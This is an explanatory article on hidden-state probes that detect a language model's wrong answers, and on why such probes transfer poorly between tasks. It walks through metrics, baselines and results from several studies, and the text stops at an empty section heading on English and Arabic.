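# Why error detectors trained on a language model's hidden states transfer poorly between tasks

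## What a hidden-state error detector is and how its transfer is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its wrong answers, such as the wrong capital for a country, tend to be as fluent as its right ones. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to detect these errors using the long lists of numbers the model computes as it writes. A small classifier given these numbers can often separate right answers from wrong ones. It does well on new questions of the kind it was trained on but usually much worse on other kinds, and researchers disagree about why.

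An error detector is any method that scores how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Most detectors in this line of research are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations without changing the model.

### Building a detector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer receives one vector per token, updates it, and passes it to the next layer. The vector that one layer computes for one token is a hidden state. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so an answer of twenty tokens yields 640 hidden states. A hidden state can carry information about its token and the text before it, but not about later text.

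Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They take questions with reference answers, such as the capital of Connecticut (Hartford), and let the model answer each one freely. An automatic rule, or in one case a second language model, compares each answer with the reference and labels it 1 if correct or 0 if wrong. They drop refusals, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from it. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers. Other models get different questions wrong, so training a detector for another model requires collecting and labeling a new set of answers.

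The choice of layer and token affects the result considerably. Middle to later layers usually work best, and Orgad and colleagues pick the layer on validation data. They found the clearest signal in the exact answer, meaning the words that determine whether the response is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence that goes on to describe the city. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, a probe on the last token that Mistral-7b-instruct generated scored 0.71, and a probe on the last token of the exact answer scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

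### Two formulas for a linear probe

A linear probe consists of a cutoff and a weight vector θ, which has one weight for each number in the hidden state h. Its score is the dot product θ·h, the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The vector θ is the probe direction, the direction in hidden-state space along which the probe separates correct from incorrect outputs.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

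p(h) = σ(θ·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and picks θ and b to minimise

−Σ [ y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h)) ]

over the training examples, with y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes cost the most. (The version in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, has no b, and its printed formula lacks the minus sign that the minimisation needs.)

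The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed in *The Geometry of Truth*, needs no optimisation. Its direction is the mean hidden state of the correct examples minus the mean hidden state of the incorrect ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

If each hidden state had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 2) for correct examples and (1, 2) for incorrect ones, subtracting the second mean from the first would give the direction (2, 0). The dot products of the two means with this direction are 6 and 2, so a cutoff halfway between them is 4.

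Marks and Tegmark preferred the simpler formula, the difference of means, because logistic regression can miss the truth direction. Suppose the hidden states represent truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. Logistic regression then tilts its direction away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps on the training data. The difference of means stays on the truth direction if the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. For new examples from the same distribution, Marks and Tegmark restore the tilt by scoring each hidden state h with θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where θ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states around their own class means.

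In practice the two formulas perform similarly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared them on medical questions in four writing styles, using four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Logistic regression averaged 0.721 and the difference of means 0.724. The difference of means scored 0.070 higher on clinical shorthand, the style furthest from the textbook prose in the training data. Both formulas can pick up a feature that correlates with correctness only in the training set. For example, if the correct training examples happen to be longer, the difference of means will also reflect length.

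### The model's own answers and other people's sentences

Orgad and colleagues test whether a model's own answer is right. Much of the literature instead gives the model a sentence that someone else wrote and trains a probe to tell whether it is true or false. The two tasks often go by the same name. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) presents its classifier as a detector for both. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes that classifier's training data as ready-made true and false sentences. The classifier was trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Liu and colleagues write of a model's correct and incorrect outputs, but they took their wrong answers from multiple-choice options, altered reference texts or OpenAI's GPT models, not from the models they probed. Marks and Tegmark are stricter, defining truth as the factuality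 of a statement and distinguishing it from correct question-answering.

A result on one task may not hold on the other, partly because of question difficulty. A model makes more errors on hard questions, so a probe on its own answers can score well by detecting difficulty alone. Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.76 on TriviaQA using hidden states from the end of the question, before Mistral-7b-instruct began its answer. Difficulty alone can't help a probe on the benchmark of Mishra and colleagues. Every question there appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so a probe that used only the question would score exactly 0.5.

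A detector trained on sentences the model did not write can use a different shortcut, because false sentences often contain a word to which the model assigns low probability. For statements that place a city in a country, Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. When a model answers by always taking its most probable next token, even its wrong answers consist of words with high probability, so low probability should be a weaker sign of error. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, similarly suspected that a model's own answers may be hard to classify because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid. For models of every size they tried, answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues used wrong answers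 written by exam writers, and leave open how these relate to the errors a deployed model produces by itself.

### Three kinds of test

An in-distribution test uses new examples from a dataset the detector was trained on, such as TriviaQA questions held out from training. A cross-domain test uses a new dataset but a familiar kind of task. For example, a detector trained on TriviaQA might be tested on Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. A cross-task test uses a kind of task that was absent from the training data, such as when a detector trained on trivia has to judge answers to arithmetic problems.

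The boundaries between tasks are a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues sorted 49 datasets into 17 tasks, but a different grouping could turn some cross-task results into cross-domain ones. Cross-domain tests can also be hard. When Mishra and colleagues moved a probe from American to Indian medical exam questions, both with four answer options, its AUROC fell by 0.21.

### Ranking, thresholds and reversed directions

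AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three correct answers score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and three wrong ones score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, there are nine ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.5 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

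Accuracy depends on the cutoff as well as the ranking. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector accepts all three correct answers and one wrong one, so it gets five of six right. Now suppose that on a new task every score is half as large. The correct answers score 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, and the wrong ones 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The AUROC is still 0.89, but with the old cutoff the detector rejects everything and its accuracy drops to 50%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.25 restores five out of six. This change in the scale of the scores without a change in their ranking is called threshold shift.

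Mishra and colleagues trained a probe for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on textbook prose, then looked for the cutoff that best balanced false positives and false negatives in each writing style. They found that this cutoff differed between writing styles within a single subject.

| Writing style | AUROC | Best cutoff | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.81 | 0.64 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
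| Patient | 0.73 | 0.97 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.68 | 1.00 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.04 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

The best cutoffs vary widely, but their exact values are noisy because there are only 200 examples per style and many scores are close to 0 or 1. Using the best cutoff, which Mishra and colleagues chose using the test labels, recovers at most 5.5 points of accuracy. Most of the loss relative to textbook prose comes from the detector ranking examples less well.

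Kadavath and colleagues report a clearer case of a detector that ranks questions well but assigns them poor probabilities. They fine-tuned a whole 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a question, rather than training a probe on an unchanged model, but the measurement problem is the same. After training on trivia alone, the detector had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.194. Lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training data lowered the Brier score to 0.042 and raised the AUROC, which had little room to improve, to 0.987.

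If a detector ranks inputs poorly on a new task, choosing a new cutoff cannot fix the ranking. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports this problem for probes that screen combinations of images and text for hazards. The probes had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67 on benchmarks they were not trained on, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for probes trained on those benchmarks. Even with a cutoff chosen using the test labels, the transferred probes caught only 7% to 15% of the hazardous inputs.

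Accuracy alone cannot show whether a probe has no information about truth on a new dataset or has a threshold that doesn't fit it. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It got 82% right on that dataset and 54% on average on eight others. They took the 54% to mean that the probe held no information about truth on those eight, but a shifted threshold could also have produced it.

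An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks wrong answers above correct ones. Marks and Tegmark found a setting where this could happen. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". If a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.30, it scores the correct answer higher in 30% of pairs, and flipping the sign of θ raises this to 70%. Folded AUROC, max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC), includes this flip, so it would be 0.70 here. Orgad and colleagues use it in their ten-dataset experiment so that a signal still counts if it reverses between datasets.

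Folding makes sense for testing whether the hidden states contain information along a given direction, but it overstates how well a detector would work in use. A probe that scores 0.30, which folding reports as 0.70, mostly flags right answers and passes wrong ones, and its user needs labelled examples from the new task to notice. Folding also raises the average score of useless probes. Two that score 0.45 and 0.55 average 0.50 before folding and 0.55 after it.

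### Two cheaper rivals

Beating 0.5 on a new task is a low bar, because simpler methods also do it. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it might write next, then converts the logits into probabilities. A logit baseline is an error detector that uses only these output numbers. Orgad and colleagues take their mean or minimum over the answer's tokens. With the minimum, a single token with a low value gives the whole answer a low score. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the minimum over the exact answer tokens scored 0.75, which is 0.10 below the in-distribution probe.

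The baseline has no weights fitted to a dataset, so it has nothing that a change of task could make obsolete. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found a similar contrast in lie detection. With the most data and full access to the model, hidden-state probes averaged 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data and 0.67 on new types. Eight numbers summarising the output probabilities transferred well, plausibly because they depend less on the kind of lie. Beyond about 560 training examples, the probes' scores on new types of lie declined while their scores on the training type kept rising.

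The probability a language model assigns to a statement depends on the statement's length and word frequency as well as its truth, as Azaria and Mitchell pointed out. Negation can also make false statements more probable than true ones. Among statements that a city is *not* in some country, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.63 between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B.

The other alternative is self-evaluation, in which the model is asked whether the answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of the "true" option as the score. Mishra and colleagues ask for yes or no and compute P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), so if "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.1, the score is 0.75. The method needs no training data, though scoring a generated answer takes another pass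 through the model. Orgad and colleagues found that one version did worse than guessing, scoring 0.40 with Mistral-7b-instruct on Winobias, a set of sentences about pronouns and occupations.

Still, asking the model whether an answer is right can be more accurate than using a probe outside the probe's training data. On the eight datasets where the TruthfulQA probe of Liu and colleagues averaged 54% accuracy, asking LLaMA2-7b-chat averaged 63%.

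## A ten-dataset test of detectors on models' own answers

In October 2024, Orgad and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on a model's answers to one dataset could find errors in its answers to nine others. Earlier evidence on transfer was mixed, and much of it came from artificial statements, so they used ordinary benchmarks and let the models answer freely. In the paper, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, they concluded that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills, but otherwise rarely do better than a simple score based on the model's output logits. This conclusion depends heavily on how they compared the probes with that score.

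### Four models and ten datasets

The test used the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, which date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Base versions continue text, and instruct versions have been trained further to follow instructions. The models always generated the most probable next token, and their answers could be any length.

Three of the datasets mainly require the model to recall facts. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that combine several facts. Orgad and colleagues built the third, Movies, from a single template for questions about who played a given character in a given film.

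Three more datasets require common-sense reasoning. In Winobias, the model decides which of two professions a pronoun refers to, sometimes against the gender stereotype. In Winogrande, the model also resolves references, for example whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." The third is a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

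In two datasets, the model gets a text that contains the answer. These are a version of HotpotQA with Wikipedia documents and Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia page. The remaining two are Math, a set of arithmetic word problems, and IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative.

Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. Winobias had about 1,500 of each, and Math had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing. The probes were logistic regressions with standard settings, and they worked best on the exact answer tokens.

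### Scores without transfer

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7b-instruct. Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the same dataset they trained it on, using the last token of the exact answer. The logit baseline, which they call their strongest, is the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens.

| Skill | Dataset | Own probe | Logit baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
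| Recalling facts | HotpotQA | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Recalling facts | Movies | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Common sense | Winobias | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Common sense | Winogrande | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Common sense | NLI | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Using a supplied text | HotpotQA with documents | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Using a supplied text | Natural Questions with page | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Arithmetic | Math | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
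| Sentiment | IMDB | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

The probe outperforms the baseline on every dataset, but by very different margins. The baseline scores close to chance on the common-sense tasks and fairly close to the probe on the factual tasks.

This baseline is also not the best one on every dataset. On Winobias, the lowest logit in the whole answer scores 0.59, compared with 0.53 for the exact answer alone. On Math, using the lowest probability instead of the lowest logit raises the score from 0.71 to 0.75. The probes still score well above both alternatives.

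In the base models, a trained probe sometimes does no better than a score taken directly from the model's token probabilities. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7b, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens scored 0.85 and the probe scored 0.84. With Llama-3-8b, both scored 0.82. A probe that learned only to measure the model's confidence could therefore have done about as well on TriviaQA.

### How the probes were moved

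For each target dataset, Orgad and colleagues first found the layer and token where a probe trained on that dataset worked best. They then trained a probe at that layer and token on each of the other datasets and tested it on the target. With ten datasets, this gives 90 pairs of training set and target for each model. They scored every pair with folded AUROC, which scores a ranking and its reverse the same.

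Both choices make transfer look better than it would be in practice. Someone who applies a trivia probe to a new task normally has no labelled answers from that task, and they would need them both to search for the best layer and token and for folding. The location matters a lot even without transfer. On Math, the probe for Mistral-7b-instruct scored 0.92 at the last exact answer token and 0.74 at the last token of the whole response.

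A low score under such generous conditions is stronger evidence against transfer than the same score in ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out better transfer at another layer or token. The best layer for a Math probe may be one where arithmetic-specific information is easy to read, while information shared with trivia might be clearer in another layer. The best combination of layer and token varies by dataset, so Orgad and colleagues suggest studying how that choice affects transfer.

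### The result before and after subtraction

Most of the transferred probes scored above 0.5, but folding lifts even useless probes slightly above 0.5, so how far the scores exceed 0.5 is more informative than how many do. Orgad and colleagues note that having most scores above 0.5 looks like support for a universal truth signal, since the same linear direction seems to work on many datasets.

They then subtracted the logit baseline's score on the target from each probe's score. A probe with an AUROC of 0.70 shows no advantage over the logits on a dataset where the baseline reaches 0.71. For most pairs, little or no advantage remained. On tasks that needed a different skill, such as sentiment analysis, the transferred probes did no better than the logits, and sometimes worse.

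The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues report that probes transferred with some success among the factual-recall datasets (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies) and among the common-sense datasets (Winobias, Winogrande and NLI). They infer that models have several skill-specific mechanisms for encoding truthfulness.

TriviaQA questions cover many subjects and phrasings, while Movies questions all have the same form. Detectors transfer within a group that contains both datasets, which suggests that a shared need for factual recall matters more for transfer than similar wording.

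However, the groups also differ in the form of their answers. Answers in the factual group are usually names or other short phrases that the model recalls from memory. In the common-sense group, the model chooses between two candidates in the sentence or among three fixed labels. A probe might transfer within a group because it has learned how errors look in one answer format. The two versions of HotpotQA could help separate these explanations, because they share questions and answers but only one supplies the documents. Orgad and colleagues place the version without documents in the factual group and don't discuss the pair.

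### A worked subtraction

Movies shows how much the subtraction can change the impression a score gives. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the logit baseline scores 0.74 there and the dataset's own probe scores 0.81. Suppose that a probe trained on another dataset scored 0.76 on Movies. (This number is invented for illustration.)

Before subtraction, the transferred probe scores 0.26 above guessing and the own probe scores 0.31 above it, so the transferred probe keeps about 84% of the own probe's advantage (0.26 / 0.31). After subtraction, the transferred probe scores 0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02 and the own probe scores 0.81 − 0.74 = 0.07, so the transferred probe keeps only about 29%.

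Both percentages are correct. The first measures how well the probe detects errors on the new dataset, and the second measures how much better it does than a method that needs no training. The second is more useful for deciding whether to train a probe.

The subtracted scores are hard to compare across targets, though. A transferred probe that matched the target's own probe would gain 0.07 on Movies and 0.39 on Winobias. A difference near zero could therefore come from a probe that transfers almost perfectly to Movies, but on Winobias it would mean that the probe is nearly useless.

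The Winogrande baseline has an AUROC of 0.48, and Orgad and colleagues do not say whether they folded the baselines before subtracting them. If they didn't, every transferred probe would automatically beat this baseline by at least 0.02, because a folded score is never below 0.5. This weak baseline could explain part of the apparent success on common-sense targets.

The subtraction takes the same amount from every probe tested on a given target, so it cannot explain why some probes do better than others there. If probes trained on Winobias and NLI do better on Winogrande than a probe trained on TriviaQA, they do better both before and after the subtraction. This comparison between training sets supports the skill groups better than whether a probe's score is positive or negative after the subtraction. Orgad and colleagues describe the groups from their heatmaps and report no statistical test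 of them.

### Trivia, arithmetic and differences between models

One result does not fit the grouping by skill. Orgad and colleagues report "asymmetric generalization from TriviaQA to Math tasks", which suggests that trivia probes worked better on arithmetic than arithmetic probes did on trivia. They do not explain the asymmetry. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that training on trivia helped rank arithmetic questions, although they fine-tuned a whole model.

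If both probes had found the same direction, transfer should work both ways, though differences in how they were trained could still make it uneven. TriviaQA supplied about five times as much training data as Math, and its questions are more varied, so its probe may rely less on features specific to one dataset. The probes were also trained at different locations in the model, each at the layer and token that worked best for the other dataset. Training both on equal amounts of data at the same set of locations would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

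The other three models showed broadly similar patterns, but they differed enough that Orgad and colleagues suggest the models may encode truthfulness differently. Some of the variation between models after subtracting the baselines could come from the baselines themselves. On IMDB, the baseline scores 0.57 for Mistral-7b and 0.87 for its instruct version. If a transferred probe scored 0.75 on both (again an invented number), it would beat the baseline by 0.18 in the base model and fall short by 0.12 in the instruct model. On Math, the baseline is 0.71 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.89 for Llama-3-8b-instruct, so a score of 0.75 would beat the first baseline but not the second.

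### Equal scores, different information

Orgad and colleagues interpret the small differences after subtraction as a sign that the transferred probes mostly use information already available in the logits. Equal AUROCs do not establish that. Two detectors can have the same score and make mistakes on different answers, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Transferred probe | Logit baseline | Sum |
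|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Correct answer B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Wrong answer C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The probe misranks only the pair B and C, and the baseline misranks only A and D. Each has an AUROC of 0.75, so the difference between them is zero. Yet adding each answer's two scores separates the correct answers from the wrong ones perfectly, which would be impossible if the probe merely gave the same ranking as the baseline.

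A positive difference can also mislead, because the baseline keeps only one logit from the answer and a probe could beat it by measuring the model's confidence more fully. On Winobias, for example, a transferred probe that scored 0.57 would beat the subtracted baseline of 0.53 but still do worse than the lowest logit in the whole answer, which scores 0.59.

To test this directly, researchers could fit a small classifier on the transferred probe's score and a logit score, then compare it with the logit score alone on held-out answers from the target task. If the classifier did better, the probe would be contributing information that the chosen logit score lacks. Researchers could fit the classifier on labelled answers from the target to find out whether that information exists, but they would have to fit it on other tasks to find out whether the information helps a detector that has never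 seen the target.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a combined detector of this kind, with probes that judge whether sentences are grammatical and receive the text's log probability as an extra input. The results suggest that the hidden states may already contain the part of the log probability that matters for grammaticality, and linear regression could recover a substantial part of the log probability from them. A correctness probe could plausibly pick up confidence in the same way, but the experiment tested grammaticality, so it doesn't show this.

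Regression offers another test. Let p be the probe's score for an answer and s its logit score. Researchers fit the line a + b·s that best predicts p, then keep the remainder:

r = p − (a + b·s).

The remainder r has no linear relation to the logit score in the examples used for the fit. If it still ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the probe contains information about correctness that a straight-line function of s does not capture. In the invented example, the remainders are about 0.41 and 0.03 for the correct answers and −0.07 and −0.37 for the wrong ones, so they separate the two groups perfectly.

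Another option is to remove an unwanted variable from the hidden states before training the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this with prompt length when predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests. A probe on the hidden states scored 0.881 over 444 programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. As a check, the experiment also removed whatever prompt length could linearly predict in each of the hidden state's 2,560 numbers. Removing a logit score instead would adapt the method to the question about transfer.

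Neither test can prove that a probe measures something other than confidence. The lowest logit is a rough measure of confidence, and a probe may be another with different errors. Combining the two would then work better than using either alone, even though both measure confidence. Adding more logit and probability scores to the baseline would make this a less likely explanation for any remaining improvement. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that hidden states contain information beyond the model's next-token predictions, but leaves open how much of it is preserved in the logits.

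Orgad and colleagues report neither a combined detector nor a regression of this kind for their transferred probes. Their subtraction shows that the probes, when used alone, usually have little practical advantage over a low-compute baseline. It does not show whether the probes contain useful information that the baseline lacks.

### Choosing between answers to one question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the needed test. It studies language models that reuse the same layers several times, and tests whether their hidden states help predict correctness beyond what answer length and token confidence already provide. Question difficulty mattered early in the reasoning. Once the baseline included difficulty, the hidden states added little in comparisons between answers to different questions, but they could still separate two answers to the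 same question, where difficulty doesn't help.

Orgad and colleagues ran a similar comparison with probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest. For Mistral-7b-instruct on Math, this gave 70% accuracy, compared with 55% for the model's usual answer and 57% for the most frequent of the 30 answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 63% with the usual answer, 67% with the most frequent answer and 71% with the probe. The gain on Winobias was small, from 77% to 79%.

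In some cases the probe chose an answer that the model rarely gave. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered Caerleon in 29 of 30 samples and Blaenavon, the correct answer, only once, but the probe picked Blaenavon. An answer's frequency reflects its probability under the model, so the probe must have used more than that probability.

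The probe did not always choose better than a majority vote. With the base version of Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the most frequent answer. This model was one of the two base models whose output probabilities detected trivia errors about as well as the probe did.

Orgad and colleagues ran this experiment only with probes trained on the task being tested. Repeating it with transferred probes would be informative. If a probe trained on trivia chose the right answer among several attempts at an arithmetic problem better than the logits did, its success could not come from recognising which problems were hard.

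### Using a separate probe for each task

Orgad and colleagues advise caution about using one probe across unrelated tasks. They recommend training a probe for a specific task, such as mathematical calculation, and building it into the system that handles that task. The system could then use the probe's score to warn users about an unreliable answer or to trigger an attempt to correct it. A task-specific probe does not always need a large training set. On Math, about 2,000 labelled answers were enough for an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 in all four models.

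## Transfer to reading comprehension, long reasoning and other languages

Moving a probe from trivia to film reviews changes the subject, the form of the answer and the skill involved, so the ten-dataset test cannot show which change makes the probe perform worse. Other tests on model-written text change the kind of error, the origin of the text or the language, and keep more of the other factors fixed. In some of these tests, the detector performs much worse after transfer. In others, it does nearly as well as a detector trained on the target data, but both do badly.

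### Three tasks with a supplied source

A model can make mistakes when summarising a news article even though everything it needs is in the prompt. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in Llama-2-13b in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*. The model summarised news articles, continued conversations using a supplied sentence of knowledge, and described restaurants from lists of attributes such as name and price range. Three annotators marked the shortest spans in each response that the source did not support.

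These labels measure whether the article supports the summary, which is not quite the same as correctness. If an article only mentions a Nubian goat and the summary adds that the breed is British, the addition counts as an error even though it is true.

CH-Wang and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that contain an error) and recall R (the share of responses with errors that the probe flags):

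F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 depends on how common errors are. If a share π of the responses contain errors, a detector that flags every response has precision π and recall 1, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). Errors appeared in 54% of the restaurant descriptions, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.70.

The best probes combined the hidden states of all tokens and layers. On new responses from the task they were trained on, they scored 0.75 for summaries, 0.94 for dialogue and 0.90 for restaurants. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on one task did not generalize to the others, and training on two tasks at once did not fix this.

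This result counts against the idea that probes transfer between tasks that need similar skills. All three tasks require the model to stick to a supplied text, so a probe for that skill should have worked on each of them. Either the skills are narrower than "using a source", or the probes learned features of each dataset that happened to accompany errors. CH-Wang and colleagues considered the second explanation and suggested that, if so, training on many more tasks might uncover a shared signal. They also said that no consistent signal may exist.

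The researchers also tested whether model size affected detection within tasks, but not between them. They fed responses from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions and trained new probes on the hidden states. Detection did not differ significantly between the three sizes. A model therefore seems to compute much of the information these probes use just by processing a response, even one that another model wrote.

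### Planted and natural errors

The same experiment includes a shift within each task, from errors people planted to errors the model made. For summaries, CH-Wang and colleagues used an existing collection of correct summaries that people had edited to make them wrong. For the other two tasks, they changed the source but not the correct human-written response. For example, if the source no longer lists a restaurant called Clowns as a pub, a response that calls it a pub becomes unsupported.

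The table gives F1 on natural errors. The guessing baseline flags responses at random, at the rate that gave the best F1 on validation data. The log-probability baseline uses the average log probability per token.

| Task | Guessing | Log probability | Probe trained on planted errors | Probe trained on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
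| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

The probes trained on planted errors never beat the log-probability baseline by more than 0.02. On restaurants they do no better than guessing, despite scoring 0.99 on new planted errors. This resembles the ten-dataset result, except that here the task stays the same.

The planted errors differ from natural ones in content, and they appear in text that people wrote, so the model's hidden states come from reading the text rather than generating it. The planted training set for summaries was also much smaller than the natural one, though the sizes matched for the other two tasks.

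Probes trained on natural errors transferred better to planted ones in two of the three tasks. They scored 0.90 on planted errors in dialogue and 0.94 on those in restaurant descriptions, compared with 0.95 and 0.99 for probes trained on planted errors. Researchers who can label only one kind of error would do better to label natural errors, at least for these two tasks.

On summaries, however, the probe trained on natural errors scored only 0.17 on planted ones. Half of those summaries contained an error, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.67. The probe must have flagged very few, and if at least half of its flags were right, it caught about 10% of the errors.

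CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that differences between their annotation instructions and those used for the edited summaries may have contributed. Only 28% of the natural summaries contained errors, so a threshold shift could also have contributed, and F1 at a fixed cutoff cannot rule this out.

### From artificial statements to generated answers

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was trained on ready-made sentences. The false ones, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", replace the right value with a random wrong one. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* describes three tests of how well this probe handles more realistic text, using Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, an older open model. The tests measure accuracy on sets with about equal numbers of true and false examples, except for a small set of continuations whose balance is not given.

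The mildest shift keeps the sentence templates but makes the false statements more plausible. For each fact, the researchers chose a wrong value that the model assigned about the same probability as the true one, or a higher probability. For example, they gave tantalum the symbol Tm, where the original dataset had Cs. They also dropped facts if the model assigned the true sentence a low probability, since it might not have learned them.

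In layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, probes trained on the original statements averaged 0.83 on original statements about a held-out topic and 0.74 on plausible ones. Training on plausible statements raised the second figure only to 0.77, so most of the drop remained. This suggests that plausible falsehoods are harder to detect, whichever statements the probe is trained on.

The next shift is to sentences the model wrote. Azaria and Mitchell had given OPT-6.7b a true statement, let it write another sentence, and had people check the result, which left 245 sentences. When their experiment was repeated at layer 28, the probe got 64% of these right, compared with 66% of the artificial statements. Choosing a new cutoff on held-out validation data raised its accuracy on the generated sentences to 72%. The best cutoff averaged 0.83, so the probe had been scoring these sentences too high. Its AUROC was 0.77.

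With only 245 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 64% is about 3 points, so the test is too small to show that transfer doesn't reduce accuracy. Still, in this case, a probe trained on artificial sentences retained useful information about generated ones and mostly needed a new cutoff.

Scores were much lower on the third test, which used TriviaQA. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the model, had GPT-4o mini compare them with the reference answer, and kept the questions for which about half the answers were right. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, probes trained on artificial statements averaged 0.71 on such statements and 0.57 on the generated answers.

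Probes trained on generated answers did almost as badly, which suggests that the low scores are not mainly a failure to transfer. The questions came from 14 quiz websites, and probes trained on answers to questions from 13 of them averaged 0.58 on the fourteenth, recovering about 0.01 of a loss of 0.14. In Llama 2-7b, probes trained on generated answers averaged 0.59 at layer 16, compared with 0.83 for probes trained and tested on artificial statements.

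The paper concludes that the probes do not generalise well to generated text. The results instead suggest that this kind of probe has little success on these answers even when trained and tested on the same dataset.

The choice of questions is probably part of why the task is hard. The model answered each question correctly about half the time, so a question's difficulty barely helps predict whether an answer is correct. A probe has to distinguish "Arthur was married to Guinevere" from "Lancelot was married to Guinevere", two answers by the same model to the same question.

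The choice of token also mattered, because the probes read the last token of each sentence, where Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal than in the exact answer. Testing probes on the exact answer token with these same balanced questions would show how much of the weakness comes from each cause.

### English and Arabic

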